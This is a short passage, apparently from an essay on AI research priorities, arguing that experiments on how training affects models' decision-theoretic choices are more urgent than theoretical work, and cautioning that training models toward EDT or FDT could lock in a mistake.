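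That reason applies more to some kinds of decision theory research than to others. Researchers can leave a new theorem about logical uncertainty for an AI system to prove, but experiments on how ordinary training affects models' choices are most useful while developers are still deciding how to train them. Larsen's worry about doing harm also applies less to these experiments, because researchers can measure the effects of training without knowing which decision theory is right. It applies more to a campaign to train models towards EDT or FDT, which could lock in a mistake.
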